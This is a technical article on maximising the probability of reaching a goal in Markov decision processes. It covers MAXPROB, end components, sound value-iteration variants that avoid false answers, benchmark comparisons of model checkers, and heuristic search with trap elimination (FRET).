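# Maximizing the probability of reaching a goal in probabilistic planning and temporal-logic control

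## States, plans and the probability of success

Probabilistic planning is the study of how to choose actions whose results depend partly on chance. For example, a robot may slip in a corridor, or a truck may take a wrong turn. When a task has a definite end, such as delivering a parcel or shutting down a machine safely, a natural objective is to make reaching that end as likely as possible. Planning researchers call this objective MAXPROB. Specialists in verification, who check hardware and software designs against mathematical specifications, study the same quantity and call it maximum reachability probability.

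Both groups model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available to the agent in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions. Most planning models also assign each action a cost, such as money, time or fuel, and mark one or more states as goals. An agent that enters a goal state stays there and incurs no further cost.

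A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. In a survey of verification methods, Baier, Hermanns and Katoen call finding a policy the central problem for MDPs. A fixed list of steps cannot replace a policy, because the right third step may depend on how the first two turned out.

### The chance of ever arriving

Suppose an agent starts in state s and follows a policy π. The goal probability, P^π(s), is the probability that the agent ever enters a goal state. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, write it as the sum, over all steps t from 1 onward, of the probability that the agent first reaches a goal state at step t. The sum has no deadline, so late arrivals count as much as early ones.

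P*(s), the maximum of P^π(s) over all policies, is the highest probability of reaching the goal from s. If P*(s) = 0, then s is a dead end, and the agent cannot reach the goal from there.

Dead ends can keep P* low. *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) describes a puzzle called Exploding Blocksworld, in which the agent has to restack blocks into given towers. Every block starts with a live charge. Each time the agent puts down a block with a live charge, the charge goes off with probability 0.3 and destroys whatever is underneath. The block is harmless after it explodes. An agent that begins in the usual way, by laying seven blocks out on the table, has a 92 percent chance of destroying the table, which makes the goal unreachable. A better policy sets off the charges on top of blocks that the final towers do not need.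 In the instance that the organisers set in 2004, even the best policy has to take two risks, each with a 0.7 chance of success, so P* from the start is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

To find P*, a planner solves a set of equations, one for each state, that carry the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman. For a goal state, P*(s) = 1. For every other state,

P*(s) = max over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · P*(s′),

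where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all the states s′ that might come next. For each action, the planner averages the success chances of the states it may lead to, weighting each by how likely it is, and keeps the highest average. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, as Chang and Bansal (2026) note in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state attains P*. The agent needs neither a memory of its past nor a coin to toss.

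MAXPROB is the problem of finding a policy whose probability of reaching the goal from the start state is P*, regardless of action costs.

The objective can also be expressed in terms of rewards, as is usual in reinforcement learning. Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues (2011), in *Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs*, give a reward of 1 for visiting the goal and 0 for everything else. A run then collects 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the expected total is the probability of success. This works only without discounting. Standard reinforcement learning multiplies a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay, so a success at step k is worth γ^k and the objective also favors speed. With γ = 0.999, a one-step route that succeeds with probability 0.99 scores about 0.989, while a twenty-step route that succeeds with probability 0.999 scores about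 0.979. A learner that maximizes discounted reward would therefore choose the route that fails ten times as often.

### A courier with three options

A small example shows how the objective behaves. A courier at the start has a parcel to deliver and three actions to choose from.

| Action | Reaches the goal | Ends in the dead end | Stays at the start | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
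| careful | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 | 20 |
| wait | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The dead end might be a parcel at the bottom of a river. Writing s₀ for the start, the Bellman equation becomes P*(s₀) = max{0.99, 0.999, P*(s₀)}. The third entry is P*(s₀) itself, because waiting leaves the courier where it was. Waiting adds no chance of success of its own, so the true value is 0.999, and a courier under MAXPROB chooses "careful". (Every number from 0.999 to 1 also satisfies that equation. This nuisance arises wherever an agent can stay forever in some set of states and actions short of the goal, an example of what the literature calls an end component.)

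"Careful" costs twenty times as much as "direct" and prevents nine failures in every thousand deliveries. Whether the added reliability is worth the added cost surely depends on the parcel, but the objective has no term for either the cost or the parcel's value. If the cost of "careful" rose from 20 to 20 million, the equation and the choice would stay the same. The size of the advantage doesn't matter either. If "careful" succeeded with probability 0.9900001, the courier would still choose it over "direct", whatever it cost.

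MAXPROB also ignores the cost of waiting. A courier that waits a million steps and then goes carefully has spent 1,000,020 units but still has a goal probability of 0.999. Under MAXPROB alone, this policy ties with leaving at once, and breaking the tie requires an additional rule about cost. A courier that waits forever has a goal probability of 0, even though it never enters the dead end.

Cost can affect the courier's choice only if it is part of the definition of success. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, study problems with a fixed budget, in which each state also records how much money is left and an agent that overspends fails even if it reaches the goal. With a budget of 10, the courier cannot afford "careful", so the best available probability of success is 0.99. With a budget of 20 or more, "careful" is again the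 best choice.

### When expected cost stops ranking plans

The older way to compare policies is by their average cost. In a stochastic shortest path (SSP) problem, the aim is to find the policy that reaches the goal at the lowest expected total cost. Eaton and Zadeh first formulated it as a pursuit problem, in which a pursuer tries to intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time. The problem had three earlier names before Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis gave it its current name in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*.

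Their analysis assumes that at least one policy is proper, meaning that it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. It also assumes that every improper policy has an infinite expected cost from at least one starting state, which holds when every action outside the goal has a positive cost. With finitely many actions, these two assumptions imply that the cost version of Bellman's equation has exactly one solution, that repeated updating converges to it from any initial guess, and that some optimal policy is proper. An agent that minimises expected cost in such a problem never has a reason to give up, since giving up has infinite expected cost, so all sensible policies are certain to reach the goal and differ only in their expected cost.

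The courier has no proper policy, so the method fails. Suppose every step in the dead end costs 1, forever. "Direct" then costs 1 plus a one-in-a-hundred chance of an infinite cost, and "careful" costs 20 plus a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same. Both expected costs are infinite, as is that of waiting forever, so the criterion cannot distinguish the three plans. Kolobov and colleagues (2012) illustrate this with an ascent of Mount Everest. If death counts as infinitely costly and every route carries some risk of death, every plan has infinite expected cost. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) gives the same reason for the usual assumption that the goal is reachable with probability 1.

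Counting costs only until the courier fails does not repair this, because failure then carries no penalty. "Direct" would cost 1 and "careful" 20, so the two policies would have different scores. But if the courier had a fourth action, discarding the parcel at a cost of 0.5, it would beat both.

A planner could instead assign a finite penalty to failure, but that requires knowing how large the penalty should be. The 2011 paper by Kolobov and colleagues gives the example of shutting down a nuclear reactor. The cost of inserting a control rod is hard to estimate, and the penalty for an unsuccessful shutdown is even harder. Maximising the probability of a successful shutdown requires neither figure. This is probably the best practical argument for MAXPROB, though it is strongest where failure is so bad that nobody would want to trade it against the cost of inserting control rods anyway.

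Chang and Bansal use two examples to distinguish the two kinds of problem. In one, an agent has two actions, each of which ends the task in a single step. The first reaches the target with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 3/4; otherwise the agent enters a sink it cannot leave. The best goal probability is 3/4, but no policy is proper, so the problem is not well posed as an SSP.

In their other example, one action leads to the target in a single step, and another leads there through a chain of k intermediate states. Both reach the target with probability 1, so MAXPROB ranks them equally. If each step costs 1, the SSP objective assigns a cost of 1 to the direct route and k + 1 to the chain. If k is 99, a MAXPROB agent may take 100 steps when one would do and still be optimal under its objective. MAXPROB remains meaningful where expected cost does not, but it ignores differences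 that almost any user would care about.

The word "proper" has two meanings in this literature. Steinmetz and colleagues call a policy proper if it is certain to end, either at the goal or in a state with no way to continue. "Direct" and "careful" are both proper in that sense, but neither is proper in the more common SSP sense.

### Where the objective came from

In planning, the objective developed alongside the field's competitions. The International Planning Competition added a probabilistic track in 2004, and its organisers created a language, PPDDL, for stating the problems. By default, a planner given a PPDDL goal should maximise the probability of achieving it. On problems of this type, Younes and colleagues ran each planner 30 times within a 15-minute limit and scored it by the percentage of runs that succeeded. They also set problems that penalised actions and rewarded reaching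 the goal, with a reward of 500 units in one blocks puzzle, so the track included the alternative of weighing success against action penalties from the start.

By 2008 the competition organisers were asking for 100 runs on each of 15 Exploding Blocks World problems, and the planner with the highest average success rate won that set. In 2011 Kolobov and colleagues observed that this scoring evaluated planners by their probability of reaching the goal. They named the criterion MAXPROB and offered a method for optimising it exactly. In a 2012 paper they worked out what planners might optimise when dead ends are unavoidable. The competition never matched MAXPROB perfectly because, as Steinmetz and colleagues point out, a time limit favours policies that reach the goal quickly, whereas MAXPROB does not reward speed.

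Probabilistic model checking, the branch of verification that deals with chance, also arrived at this quantity. Klauck, Steinmetz and colleagues, in *Bridging the Gap Between Probabilistic Model Checking and Probabilistic Planning*, observe that the two communities developed their methods largely independently, although their models are similar. In verification, *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (2025) writes P_max for what planners call P* and R_min for the lowest expected cost, and names PRISM and Storm as tools that compute such quantities. Reaching a set of states also matters to verification researchers because many other objectives, including tasks in temporal logic (a formal language for requirements that unfold over time), reduce to variants of this one, as *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024)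 explains.

Anyone who adopts the objective still has to decide whether they need the maximum at all. Steinmetz and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding the best policy, finding one that meets a given threshold, and computing the best probability to within a given error. If the courier's employer asks for 0.98, either route will do. At 0.995 only "careful" qualifies, and at 0.9995 the planner should report that no policy exists. Another decision is whether cost should count, and if so, whether it may only break ties or may also justify a slightly higher risk. A MAXPROB courier will take a route with a success probability of 0.9999 even at a hundred times the cost of "careful". The accuracy of the model's probabilities is a separate concern. Many real estimates of risk are too imprecise to distinguish 0.99 from 0.999, and a courier that has to learn its odds from experience may need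 thousands of deliveries to tell them apart.

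## Computing the highest success probability without a false answer

The Bellman equation for P* sets one condition per state, and a realistic model can have millions of states. Planners and model checkers usually solve it by value iteration, which starts from a crude guess and improves it by repeated substitution. The method is simple and often fast, but its standard form can return a badly wrong number without warning. It may stop while still far from P*, and the equation may have more than one solution.

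### Value iteration, step by step

1. Give every goal state the value 1 and every dead end the value 0. A search of the model's graph finds the dead ends, because only the possible transitions matter here, not how likely they are.
2. Give every other state the value 0 as a first guess.
3. Apply the Bellman equation to each of these other states, using the current values of the possible next states on the right-hand side. The result becomes the state's new value.
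4. Repeat step 3 until no value changes by more than a small threshold.

Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, give 10⁻⁶ as the default threshold in most probabilistic model checkers.

After k rounds, a state's value is the highest probability of reaching the goal within k steps. The values therefore never decrease, never exceed P*, and approach P* as k grows. For the courier, the first round gives max{0.99, 0.999, 0} = 0.999 and the second changes nothing, so the procedure stops with the right answer.

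### Stopping too early

Suppose instead that the courier has to ring a doorbell to deliver the parcel. At each ring, the customer comes to the door with probability 9 × 10⁻⁷, a thief snatches the parcel with probability 1 × 10⁻⁷, and otherwise nothing changes. The courier may ring as often as it likes. Delivery is nine times as likely as theft at each ring, so P* is 0.9.

The first round of value iteration produces 9 × 10⁻⁷. This differs from the initial 0 by less than 10⁻⁶, so the procedure stops and returns a success probability a million times too small.

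Some tools test the relative change instead, dividing each change by the new value. With the same threshold, this test still stops the iteration too early, after about 693,000 rounds, when the value has reached 0.45, half the true figure. This happens because each round at the doorbell removes only a millionth of the remaining error. An absolute threshold of 10⁻¹² would reduce the error to about 10⁻⁶, but the ratio of error to threshold would be different in another model, and the user has no simple way to learn it beforehand. Hartmanns and Kaminski write that the threshold has in general "no formal relation whatsoever" to the final error.

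Established tools make this mistake. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, ran PRISM and Storm on a small model whose true value is 0.75. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, both returned 0.7248. With a threshold of 10⁻⁸, they returned 0.7497, which is still wrong by about 30,000 times the threshold. PRISM uses a similar stopping rule to calculate how often a system visits each state in the long run. Meggendorfer (2023), in *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions*, shows that this rule can give arbitrarily wrong results on a model with only four states.

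A wrong value can also lead to a wrong policy. Suppose the courier can walk to the doorbell or hand the parcel to a stranger, who delivers it with probability 0.5. After two rounds, value iteration assigns 0.5 to handing over the parcel and about 0.0000018 to walking to the doorbell. No value changed by more than 10⁻⁶ in the second round, so value iteration stops and selects the stranger, although walking to the doorbell would succeed with probability 0.9.

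Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues built a family of test models that mislead value iteration in the same way in *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*. From the start, the agent enters one of two chains of n states, one leading to the goal and the other to a dead end. In each chain state it can "move", which takes it one step along but sends it back to the start half the time, or "jump", which lands it at the goal or the dead end with equal probability. Jumping looks best at first, but as better values spread slowly back along the chains, moving proves better in all but one of the chain states, and P* is 2/3. With n = 20, plain value iteration in both Storm and mcsta, another model checker, returned 0.500, the value of jumping.

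### The waiting trap

The difficulty in the original courier problem is the action "wait", not slow progress that triggers the stopping rule too early. This action lets every number from 0.999 to 1 satisfy the Bellman equation. P* is always the smallest solution, and iteration from 0 converges to it from below. Iteration from 1 stays at 1, because every round gives max{0.99, 0.999, 1} = 1. This matters because a reliable stopping rule needs an upper bound as well as a lower one.

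Waiting can also make the policy fail after the planner has found the right value. Given P*(s₀) = 0.999, "wait" leads with certainty to a state worth 0.999, so it ties with "careful". A greedy policy, which takes any action with the highest average, may therefore choose "wait" every time, in which case the courier never arrives.

Both problems come from end components. An end component is a set of states together with at least one action for each of them. These actions never lead out of the set, and an agent that uses only them can get from any state in the set to any other. An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it. Two end components that share a state combine into a larger one, so maximal ones never overlap. In the courier example, the start state with the action "wait" is a maximal end component. The actions "direct" and "careful" do not belong to it because they lead out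 of the start state.

An agent inside an end component can reach any of its states with probability 1, so every state in it has the same P*. A solver can therefore collapse each maximal end component into a single state, keeping only the actions that may lead outside. If a component has no way out and does not contain the goal, the merged state is a dead end with value 0. Collapsing leaves P* unchanged, and afterwards every policy ends at the goal or in a dead end with probability 1. The Bellman equation then has exactly one solution. For the courier, the equation becomes P*(s₀) = max{0.99, 0.999}.

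Translating a policy back to the original model takes care. Suppose the courier can walk between two depots, A and B, where "direct" is available only at A and "careful" only at B. The two depots and the walks between them form an end component, and in the collapsed model the best action is "careful". In the original model, both depots have the value 0.999, so at B "walk to A" ties with "careful", and a greedy courier might walk back and forth between the depots forever.

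*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) includes a proof that contains a safe method. The solver finds a state in the component where the chosen exit action is available, here B. It then builds a policy that uses only the component's internal actions and reaches B with probability 1. One way to do this is to work backwards from B. The solver first gives each state that has an internal action that might lead straight to B that action. It then does the same for the remaining states with an internal action that might lead to one of those states, and so on. Internal actions never leave the component, and every state now has some chance of progress towards B, so the agent eventually gets there and takes the exit action.

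Anyone who iterates from below and needs only a good policy can use a precaution that requires less computation. The solver stores an action for each state and replaces it only when another action has a strictly higher value. For the original courier, the solver stores "careful" in the first round and keeps it, because "wait" can only tie with it later. Even if the iteration stops early, the resulting policy succeeds with at least the probability that the iteration has reached. The policy may still be far from the best, as in the example of the stranger and the doorbell.

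Planners that explore only part of a model have to find and remove such traps while they search.

### Bounds on both sides

Haddad and Monmege, and also Brázdil and colleagues, published interval iteration in 2014. It addresses the stopping problem by running value iteration twice in parallel on the collapsed model. One run starts from 0 in every undecided state and never exceeds P*. The other starts from 1 and never falls below P*. Once the two values differ by less than 2ε, their midpoint is within ε of P*.

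In the doorbell example, the lower value after k rounds is 0.9 × (1 − 0.999999ᵏ) and the upper value is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999999ᵏ, so the gap between them is 0.999999ᵏ. The answer is trustworthy, but the gap takes about 13.8 million rounds to shrink to 10⁻⁶. A user who only wants to know whether P* exceeds 0.5 can stop after about 811,000 rounds, when the lower value passes 0.5.

Haddad and Monmege also proved an upper bound on the number of rounds interval iteration needs, and Kohlen and colleagues have since checked the proof by computer. Let η be the smallest transition probability in the model, and let I be a number of steps within which every policy, from every state, has some chance of reaching the goal or a dead end. That chance is at least η^I, so after n blocks of I rounds the gap is at most (1 − η^I)ⁿ. For the doorbell, where η is 10⁻⁷ and I is 1, the bound is 138 million rounds, ten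 times as many as the method needs. The bound guarantees that the gap closes in exact arithmetic, but it is a poor estimate of running time.

Quatmann and Katoen's sound value iteration can be much faster. After k rounds, it has computed two numbers for each undecided state: x, the probability that the agent has reached the goal within k steps, and y, the probability that it is still in an undecided state. Consider first a single fixed policy, and let p be the highest success probability among the undecided states. From the state with this probability, the agent can succeed either within k steps or later, from an undecided state where its chance is at most p. Hence p ≤ x + y·p for that state's x and y, which gives p ≤ x/(1 − y). The same reasoning bounds the lowest success probability from below, so the true values of all undecided states lie between the smallest and the largest x/(1 − y).

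One ring of the doorbell gives x = 9 × 10⁻⁷ and y = 0.999999, so x/(1 − y) is 0.9. With only one undecided state, the smallest and largest ratios are equal, so the method stops after one round with the exact answer. In one of Quatmann and Katoen's examples, which has three undecided states, the method takes three rounds. By then the agent has reached the goal with probability only 0.00003 and is still undecided with probability 0.99996, but the ratio is already exactly 0.75.

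The problem is harder when the agent has a choice of actions, because one action may offer a higher chance of success now while another leaves more possibilities open. The better choice depends on the value of those possibilities, which the algorithm is still computing. It therefore chooses actions using the current upper bound, records how far the bound could fall before an earlier choice would no longer be the best, and never lowers the bound past that point. In another of the paper's examples, where the true maximum is 0.5, the ratio alone would have set the upper bound to 0.29, but this safeguard kept it at 0.75.

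Quatmann and Katoen prove that their algorithm always ends with an answer within ε of P* if the end components have been collapsed. But Kohlen and colleagues report that the published pseudocode contains a subtle omission, which shows up on only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark collection.

Optimistic value iteration, from Hartmanns and Kaminski, relies on the fact that ordinary value iteration usually gets close to the true values, though it doesn't guarantee how close. The method runs ordinary value iteration until the usual test stops it, then adds a small margin to every value to get u, a guess at an upper bound on P*. It then applies one more round to u. If no value rises, u is an upper bound, because iteration from 0 starts below u, a round applied to smaller values never gives larger results, and a round applied to u does not exceed u, so iteration from 0 can never exceed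 u. If the guess fails, the algorithm tightens its threshold, resumes ordinary iteration and tries again.

Hartmanns and Kaminski illustrate the method on a small model whose true value is 0.5, using a margin of 0.05. Ordinary iteration first stops at 0.42, and adding the margin gives a guess of 0.47. The next round raises the guess to 0.476, so the algorithm rejects it. On the second attempt, iteration reaches about 0.474, so the guess is about 0.524. The next round lowers it to 0.519 and raises no other state's guess, which proves that the guesses are upper bounds.

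This proof works even when the model has end components, because P* is the smallest solution of the Bellman equation and the argument only concerns iteration from 0. However, optimistic value iteration is not guaranteed to finish. A guess can be a valid upper bound and still fail the test, and in principle this could happen every time. Hartmanns and Kaminski never saw this on a practical model, but the later study by Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues includes several models with end components on which the method finishes only after the end components are collapsed. Progress can also still be slow. In the doorbell example, a guess with a margin of 10⁻⁶ passes only once ordinary iteration has come within 10⁻⁶ of 0.9.

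| Method at the doorbell | Rounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, absolute threshold 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.0000009, wrong |
| Value iteration, relative threshold 10⁻⁶ | about 693,000 | 0.45, wrong |
| Interval iteration, gap of 10⁻⁶ | about 13.8 million | 0.9, with proven bounds |
| Optimistic value iteration, margin of 10⁻⁶ | at least 13.7 million | 0.9, with proven bounds |
| Sound value iteration | 1 | 0.9, with proven bounds |

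Collapsing loops is the step that changes most when an opponent makes some of the choices. Suppose the agent at state A can leave with a 0.9 chance of success or go to state B. At B, an opponent who wants the agent to fail can send it back to A or out of the loop with a 0.1 chance of success. Play could continue forever between the two states, but the best chance the agent can guarantee is 0.9 from A and only 0.1 from B, so merging them would give a wrong answer. In 2022, Eisentraut and colleagues published a stopping criterion for such games, and Azeem and colleagues adapted optimistic value iteration to them.

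### Wrong answers on benchmark models

Quatmann and Katoen found sound value iteration about 20 percent faster on average than interval iteration in their own tests on 130 combinations of model and question. Hartmanns and Kaminski then compared all the methods on 94 combinations. Every method except plain value iteration was correct wherever they had a reference answer. Optimistic value iteration usually took less than 50 percent longer than plain value iteration, and where it took much longer, plain value iteration had often returned a wrong answer. They concluded that there was no longer an excuse for leaving sound methods out of model checkers.

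The comparative study by Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, whose journal version appeared in March 2026, has less clear-cut results. Its main test set has 80 problems, 71 of them with reference answers, and covers expected costs and rewards as well as goal probabilities. The set includes models with substantial end components, which their earlier comparison lacked. An answer counts as wrong if its relative error exceeds 0.1%.

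| Method | Wrong answers in Storm | Wrong answers in mcsta |
|---|---|---|
| Plain value iteration | 5 | 7 |
| Optimistic value iteration | 0 | 2 |
| Sound value iteration | 0 | 13 |
| Interval iteration | 0 | 12 |

In mcsta, two of the three methods with a guarantee did worse than the one without. The study attributes this at least partly to bugs in the code that collapses end components. Proving an algorithm correct does not rule out mistakes in its implementation, and this step is easy to get wrong. No guaranteed method was clearly the fastest. Storm's versions of optimistic value iteration and interval iteration each solved 77 of the 80 problems, and switching between Storm and mcsta made about as much difference as switching methods.

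The study's measure of error is too coarse for very safe plans. If a solver reported 0.9999 for the courier's "careful" route, the answer would count as correct because it is within one part in a thousand of the true value, 0.999. But the implied risk of failure would be one in ten thousand instead of one in a thousand. When the last fraction of a percent matters, it is better to compare the gap between the bounds with the chance of failure, 1 − P*, than with P*.

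Two older methods avoid premature stopping in theory. Linear programming replaces the Bellman equation with inequalities that require each state's value to be at least the average value of the next state under every action, then finds the smallest values that satisfy them. It can do this in polynomial time, whereas value iteration may need exponentially many rounds. Policy iteration starts with some policy, computes its probability of reaching the goal from every state, switches to actions that raise that probability, and repeats until no switch improves it.

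In practice, both depend on software that has its own tolerances. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues ran two leading linear programming solvers, Gurobi and HiGHS, with several settings. At a tolerance of 10⁻³, Gurobi gave 9 wrong answers on the 80 problems and HiGHS gave 8. At 10⁻⁹, neither gave a wrong answer, but Gurobi solved only 61 problems within the limits and HiGHS only 56. No fixed tolerance is safe for every model. On the chains with "move" and "jump", Gurobi's default setting is reliable up to n = 18 and Storm's policy iteration up to n = 20. Beyond those values, both return about 0.5.

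Policy iteration can return a wrong answer even when each policy is evaluated to within a guaranteed error ε. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues prove this with a model in which one action leads to success with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.5. The better action goes through a state from which the process may take a very long time to finish. Errors within ε can hide this action's advantage, so policy iteration keeps the worse action and stops at about 0.1.

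### Rounding errors and machine-checked solvers

The methods so far assume exact arithmetic, but ordinary programs use floating-point numbers, which keep only about sixteen significant digits. Each rounding error is tiny, but the errors can add up over millions of rounds. Rounding can also stop iteration too early. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues point out that on long enough chains the improvement in each round is smaller than the computer can represent, so even a sound method can't reach the true value.

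Exact fractions remove rounding errors but require much more computation. Rational search, an exact variant of value iteration, solved only 25 of the 80 problems in the comparative study. Kohlen and colleagues use a less computationally demanding method that controls the direction of rounding, which modern processors support. Their version of interval iteration rounds every calculation of the lower bound down and every calculation of the upper bound up. Rounding can then make the interval wider than necessary, but it can't push P* outside it.

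They proved this in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. The proof covers both interval iteration and the low-level code that carries it out. It guarantees that the two numbers are valid bounds whenever the program stops, but not that they come close together in floating-point arithmetic. On all 49 benchmark problems, which had between one million and 100 million states, the program reached a gap of 10⁻⁶ in about the same time as unverified programs.

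The guarantee does not cover the steps that prepare the model for the solver. Kohlen and colleagues placed their solver inside mcsta, which still uses unverified code to read the model and collapse its end components. The comparative study reported suspected bugs in the collapse. Verified code for finding maximal end components has existed since 2024, but in 2025 Kohlen and colleagues still listed verifying the collapse as future work.

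One can verify a solver's answers instead of the solver itself. A certificate is extra evidence that accompanies a result and lets a separate, simpler program check it. For an upper bound, the checker can use the test from optimistic value iteration, which applies one round to the proposed values and confirms that none of them rises. Only the checker then has to be correct, however complicated the solver is. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) is about such certificates.

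Lower bounds need more evidence. The mirror-image test would check that one round lowers none of the proposed values. In the courier problem, a proposed value of 1 passes this test because "wait" gives 1 again, but the true value is 0.999. The certificate must therefore also show that the agent makes progress, for instance by proving that every end component has been collapsed. Kohlen and colleagues sketch such a scheme for interval iteration, but they note that the checker has to read the whole collapsed model, so checking a very large one may be slow.

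### Choosing a method and spotting a bad answer

For most models, optimistic value iteration or interval iteration on a collapsed model is a reasonable default. Sound value iteration is worth trying when the bounds close slowly, as in the doorbell example. However, on 200 models from a system for monitoring risk at run time, in which many transitions lead back to the start, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues found that methods based on value iteration did clearly worse than policy iteration and linear programming. If the model is small enough, policy iteration with exact fractions removes both rounding and stopping errors, and with suitable preprocessing it solved 50 of the study's 80 problems.

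A single number with no upper bound is suspect, however many digits it has. An answer is also suspect if tightening the threshold changes it by much more than the old threshold, as happened when PRISM's and Storm's answers went from 0.7248 to 0.7497. If the upper bound stays at 1 after the lower bound has settled, the cause is usually an uncollapsed end component.

The most useful check is to fix the recommended policy and calculate its goal probability separately. If the policy makes the courier wait forever, this check gives 0, whatever value the solver reported for the start state. But a policy that passes may still not be the best one, and repeating the calculation with a slightly different threshold may not reveal an error. In the doorbell example, the calculation stops after one round and gives 0.0000009 with a threshold of either 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶.

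## Finding the safest plan in very large problems

The methods in the previous section keep a value for each state the agent might reach. Planning problems usually describe these states through variables, such as the position of each truck and the condition of each road, and every new variable multiplies the number of possible states. Twenty roads that are each either open or blocked give more than a million combinations. In tests by Steinmetz and colleagues, value iteration failed only when it ran out of time or memory while still listing the reachable states, never because it converged too slowly.

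A planner that knows the start state can often ignore most other states by using heuristic search, which explores only the states that a promising policy might visit.

### Searching with an optimistic estimate

Heuristic search gives each newly discovered state an admissible starting value, meaning one that is no lower than its P*. The value 1 is always admissible, and a recognized dead end can start at 0. From the start state, the search follows the actions that currently look best, adds the states they lead to, and updates the values with the Bellman equation, which can only lower them. In a problem without loops, the search can stop once updates no longer change the value of any state that the best-looking policy might visit. The other actions have optimistic values that are no higher, so none of them can be better.

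Suppose the courier cannot wait but has a new action, "shortcut", which loses the parcel with probability 0.01 and otherwise leads into an old town with a million states. Even if delivery from the old town were certain, the shortcut would succeed with probability only 0.99. "Careful" succeeds with probability 0.999, so the planner can reject the shortcut without exploring the old town. If the shortcut lost the parcel with probability only 0.0005, then to reject it the planner would have to explore the town until its estimate of success from there fell below about 0.9995.

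Search algorithms differ mainly in the order they explore states. Labeled real-time dynamic programming (LRTDP) simulates runs from the start, updates the states it passes through, and labels those whose values have settled. AO* grows a graph one unexplored state at a time. Depth-first methods follow each branch to its end before turning back.

### Finding, revising and eliminating traps

If the courier can wait, optimistic search runs into the waiting trap. The start state's value stays at 1 and "wait" looks like the best action, so the search stops with a wrong value and a plan in which the courier never leaves.

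The 2011 paper that named MAXPROB also introduced a remedy, FRET, which stands for "find, revise, eliminate traps":

1. Run heuristic search from an admissible estimate until the values it relies on stop changing.
2. Build the greedy graph. This contains the start state, every action that ties for best there, every state those actions may lead to, every action that ties for best in those states, and so on.
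3. Look for traps, which are sets of non-goal states that no action in the greedy graph ever leaves.
4. Collapse each trap into a single state and keep only the actions that may lead out of it.
5. Repeat from step 1 until the greedy graph contains no trap, then read the policy off the graph.

A trap is an end component of the greedy graph, so step 4 is the same collapse that interval iteration needs, except that FRET collapses only the traps it encounters. In the courier example, the first search ends with a value of 1, and step 4 removes "wait". The second search gives 0.999, and the greedy graph now contains only "careful". The procedure always ends because a finite problem has finitely many possible traps.

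### The slowdown when success is certain

Kolobov and colleagues found in 2012 that FRET can be slow. They solved six problems from Exploding Blocks World and fifteen from Drive, another competition domain, using two methods. One used FRET to find P* and then looked for the lowest-cost policy that attains it. The other assigned a penalty of 500 to failure and minimized expected cost, which requires no trap elimination. The penalty was high enough for both criteria to favor the same policy, but the penalty method was at least ten times faster on every problem. The difference was greatest where the agent could reach the goal with certainty.

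The safest problems are the worst affected. If a problem has no dead ends, P* is 1 everywhere, so the only admissible estimate is 1 for every state. FRET therefore starts with the right answer. This estimate is already a fixed point of the Bellman equation, because any average of ones is 1.

However, the waiting courier's false value of 1 was also a fixed point. To rule out such a trap, FRET has to build the greedy graph. Because every action ties at 1, this graph contains every reachable state and every action, so the search saves nothing. The same happens to a lesser degree in problems with unavoidable dead ends.

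The small penalty did not explain the difference in speed, because raising it from 500 to 500 million changed the penalty method's running time by a factor of at most 1.5. Part of FRET's extra work goes into proving that a policy certain to reach the goal exists, which standard algorithms for stochastic shortest path problems assume.

Steinmetz and colleagues later removed much of this work with a variant called FRET-π. In step 2, it follows only the action that the current policy would take in each state and ignores ties. The final policy is still optimal, because the values never fall below P* and a settled policy with no traps achieves the value that the search assigns to it.

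FRET-π can visit far fewer states than the original FRET. On one problem from Zenotravel, a competition domain in which some policy reaches the goal with certainty, FRET-π visited 2,700 states, while the original FRET visited about 309,000, as many as value iteration. But FRET-π removes fewer traps at a time, so it may need many more rounds of search. On four problems from NoMystery, a delivery domain, it visited 433,000 states on average instead of 2.6 million, but took 627 seconds instead of 134. It needed more than 20,000 rounds on such problems, compared with about 11 for the original FRET.

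### Recognizing dead ends by assuming perfect luck

In the example of the old town, the planner could reject the shortcut because one outcome was a known dead end. Planners usually detect dead ends by replacing each uncertain action with several certain ones, one for each outcome, and letting the agent pick. "Direct" becomes two actions, "direct and deliver" and "direct and lose the parcel". If the agent can't reach the goal from a state even when it picks the outcomes, P* is 0 there.

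Answering that question exactly can take a long time, so planners use quick estimates from classical planning, which handles problems without chance. These estimates never exceed the true cost of reaching the goal, so an infinite estimate means the state is a dead end. In a problem with a budget, a finite estimate also rules out a state if it exceeds what is left. If the courier has 12 units left and even the luckiest route needs at least 15, the planner can set the state's value to 0 and skip the states beyond it.

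Steinmetz and colleagues tried a detector that recognizes every dead end, but in most domains building it took more time than it saved in search.

### A comparison on 1,089 problems

Before 2016, the only published test of heuristic search for exact MAXPROB used one algorithm on one domain, Exploding Blocks. The search used dead-end detection but value iteration did not, so it was unclear whether the speedup came from the search or the dead-end detection.

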